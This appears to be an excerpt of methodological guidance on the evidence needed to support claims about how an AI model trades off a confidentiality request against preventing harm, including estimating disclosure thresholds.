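> A request for confidentiality made the model less likely to disclose information in 46 of 50 combinations of wording and task. In all 50, when silence would have caused a serious injury, the model disclosed the information in most cases despite the request.

A study can support the first sentence only with matched versions of the same scenarios, and the second only with scenarios in which the two considerations conflict. Some of the wordings and tasks should let the model write freely or act, because it may behave differently then than when it chooses from a list of options. The study should also describe the four exceptions, because a reader may care about one of those settings.

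A strong claim gives a rate at which the model trades one thing for another:

> In workplace cases like these, the model usually breaks a confidence once keeping it would cost a colleague more than about $2,000 (95% interval: $1,400 to $2,900).

To support this, the researcher has to vary the loss over a wide range and show that disclosure rises steadily with it. The threshold should be similar across wordings and tasks. The fitted rule should also predict choices in new scenarios better than a simple rule such as disclosing whenever anyone would lose money. If the researcher derives other trade-off rates, all the rates should be consistent. For example, if a $2,000 loss and a minor injury each just outweigh the same request, the model should be roughly indifferent between preventing the loss and preventing the injury.

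The four disclosure rates can't support a claim of this kind, because the experiment had only one level of harm. If every harmful case involved a loss of $100,000, a model with a threshold of $50 and one with a threshold of $50,000 could produce the same table.
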